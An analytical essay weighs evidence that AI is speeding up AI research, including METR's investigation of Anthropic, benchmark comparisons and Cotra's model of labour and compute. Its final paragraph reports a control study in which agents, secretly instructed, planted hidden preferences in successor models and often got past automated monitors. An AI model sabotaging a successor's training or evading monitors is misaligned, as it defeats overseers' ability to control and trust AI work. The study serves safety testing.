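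METR tested models on a kind of research idea that nobody can check automatically. In November, it added tasks that depend on judgment to its existing tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although some of their other abilities were still growing exponentially.

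A model designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had already decided that for every Researcher. How bad the result is depends on how many designs by outside human researchers the same staff would have accepted.

Opus 5.5 doesn't always beat people on tasks with a clear score either. FrontierML, which Clark described in *Import AI 481*, has 21 machine-learning tasks. In each, an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data, and does everything from choosing the model's design to setting up the training.

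| | Gain in mean score with $10 | Gain in mean score with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 |

With 20 times the money, Opus 5.5 finished less than three points above the person's score with $10. The comparison depends on a single human baseline, and the extra money helped the model more than it helped the person. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Opus 5.5 is generally twice as efficient as a good researcher. FrontierML includes the programming and purchasing that TasteVal removes, so the model may be losing its advantage there.

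Clark's prediction has more support in the interpretation of experiments, which TasteVal doesn't grade. *Import AI 482* describes SciResearch-Eval, a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which an agent measures a material's thermal properties. The agent designs its own experiments and has a simulator that may leave out some of the real physics. It has to report each property with a 95% interval, so it loses marks for being confidently wrong. When the simulator was missing physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models were not reliable. Heat conduction is very different from language-model training, but research on either requires noticing when an instrument gives misleading results.

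### The case for less than 10%

*Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a reply to Clark's May forecast, puts the chance of AI improving itself without people by 2028 at less than 10%, but allows that this could happen by 2036. It argues that AI development, like any complex system, has bottlenecks where people must intervene, and that these may shift every few months as AI takes over one step and another becomes the obstacle.

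Much of the gap between 10% and 60% depends on whether the obstacles will be overcome separately or together. Suppose a self-improving system needs ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of existing by the end of 2028. If the ten are independent, the chance of all ten existing is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If they all depend on the same general improvement in models, they will tend to arrive together, and the chance is closer to 90%.

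TasteVal gives some support to the second view, because the compute multiplier follows general capability closely. METR's evaluation-design task supports the first, because models couldn't design any evaluation that METR wanted to use, even though that same autumn they outperformed the best of a few experts at designing experiments.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI systems have become good at directing experiments, the companies that use them should be making faster progress. The best public evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's team worked there between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark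 scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment was that the pace of progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

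With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. That is close to the increase of roughly a third that TasteVal's own models show on the Epoch index after December 2025. The two figures come from similar benchmarks, so they don't confirm each other independently. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's older scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

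The indices also differ in content. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. A company that concentrates on coding would therefore appear to improve faster on Anthropic's index.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation with the estimate for all developers gives only 1.3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

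The grounds for the 80% are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can compare the 1.9 with public indices, but they can't check METR's explanation of what caused it.

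METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contributions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

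### A number just below two

Whether the figure was above or below 2 mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

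The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

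In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and Cotra believed it already had. Anthropic's public statement in August probably understated its progress, since a company that wanted to exaggerate would hardly have chosen that wording.

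Anthropic's earlier evidence was much weaker. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey cited in the company's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's employees now informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, according to Cotra, and Clark said in his lecture that the company's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Neither number measures how much faster the research goes, since an engineer who writes ten times as much code may still wait just as long for a training run.

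### Reasoning models as another cause

The faster pace may have a different cause. In a post on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) to work through a problem before answering. AI agents weren't good enough at that time to explain the speed-up.

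Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. So Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The field is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if each change had been a new acceleration of the whole field.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also connects faster progress with reasoning models. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and two separate straight lines generally fitted those three best. METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the change in late 2025. METR's 80% figure applies to what is keeping the pace high now.

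A new training method would give progress a new, roughly constant speed, while AI that speeds up AI research should keep progress accelerating. One year of data from one company is too little to tell the two explanations apart. Anthropic's unreleased models are some evidence of continued acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included them. But these models fit a steady new rate of 1.9 about as well.

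### What a better experimenter adds to a company

Even if Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 held inside a company, the company wouldn't make progress 2.3 times as fast, because models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms. By Cotra's reasoning about METR's result, if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

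Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. In Cotra's simple version the two matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). Tripling that rate with the same chips would take nine times the labour.

In this formula, an experimenter who needs less than half the GPU hours has the same effect as a larger *C*. If every experiment became 2.3 times as efficient, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5. The table applies Cotra's assumptions to that case and to gains in labour.

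| Change inside the company | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments 2.3 times as efficient | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Labour 4 times as productive | 2.0 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Both | 3.0 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Labour 9 times as productive | 3.0 | 2.0–2.3 |

Better experiments alone would speed up overall progress by about 30%. Combined with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported earlier, they would be enough to double the pace of progress. This matches METR's estimate, but the match is suspect because the fourfold figure is probably too high and may already include the benefit of better experiments.

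The table describes only the start of an acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic now needs a tenfold gain. She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than ten times as many employees.

It is also doubtful that the 2.3 figure would hold inside an AI company, because it comes from small experiments, run one at a time, on problems someone else chose. A model that is good at adjusting a plan has fewer chances to do so in a company that runs many large experiments at once, especially when each round takes a week and costs millions of dollars.

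Human decisions take time too. Suppose a ten-day project consists of four days of programming, four days of experiments, and two days in which people choose the direction and review the work. If experiments become 2.3 times as fast, the project takes 7.7 days, which is 1.3 times as fast overall. If programming also becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 4.1 days, and human work makes up nearly half of that. The next improvement in experimental taste would then save very little time.

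METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against the idea that human work will soon hold up progress. Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether METR looked at review time, large experiments or something else.

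A company could save the review time by letting AI systems approve one another's work, but this carries a risk that Scale AI tested in RSI Control Arena. Its researchers gave agents an ordinary task in training a successor model, along with a secret instruction, such as to plant a hidden preference in that model. In *Import AI 481*, Clark reports that the agents installed the hidden change in 36% of 374 runs. Automated monitors missed many of the attacks when set to a strict threshold. The agents were following instructions, so the test doesn't show that a model would sabotage its successor unprompted, but the results still give companies a reason to have people review the work even after AI can do the research. Clark told his audience at the IMF meeting that Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply.
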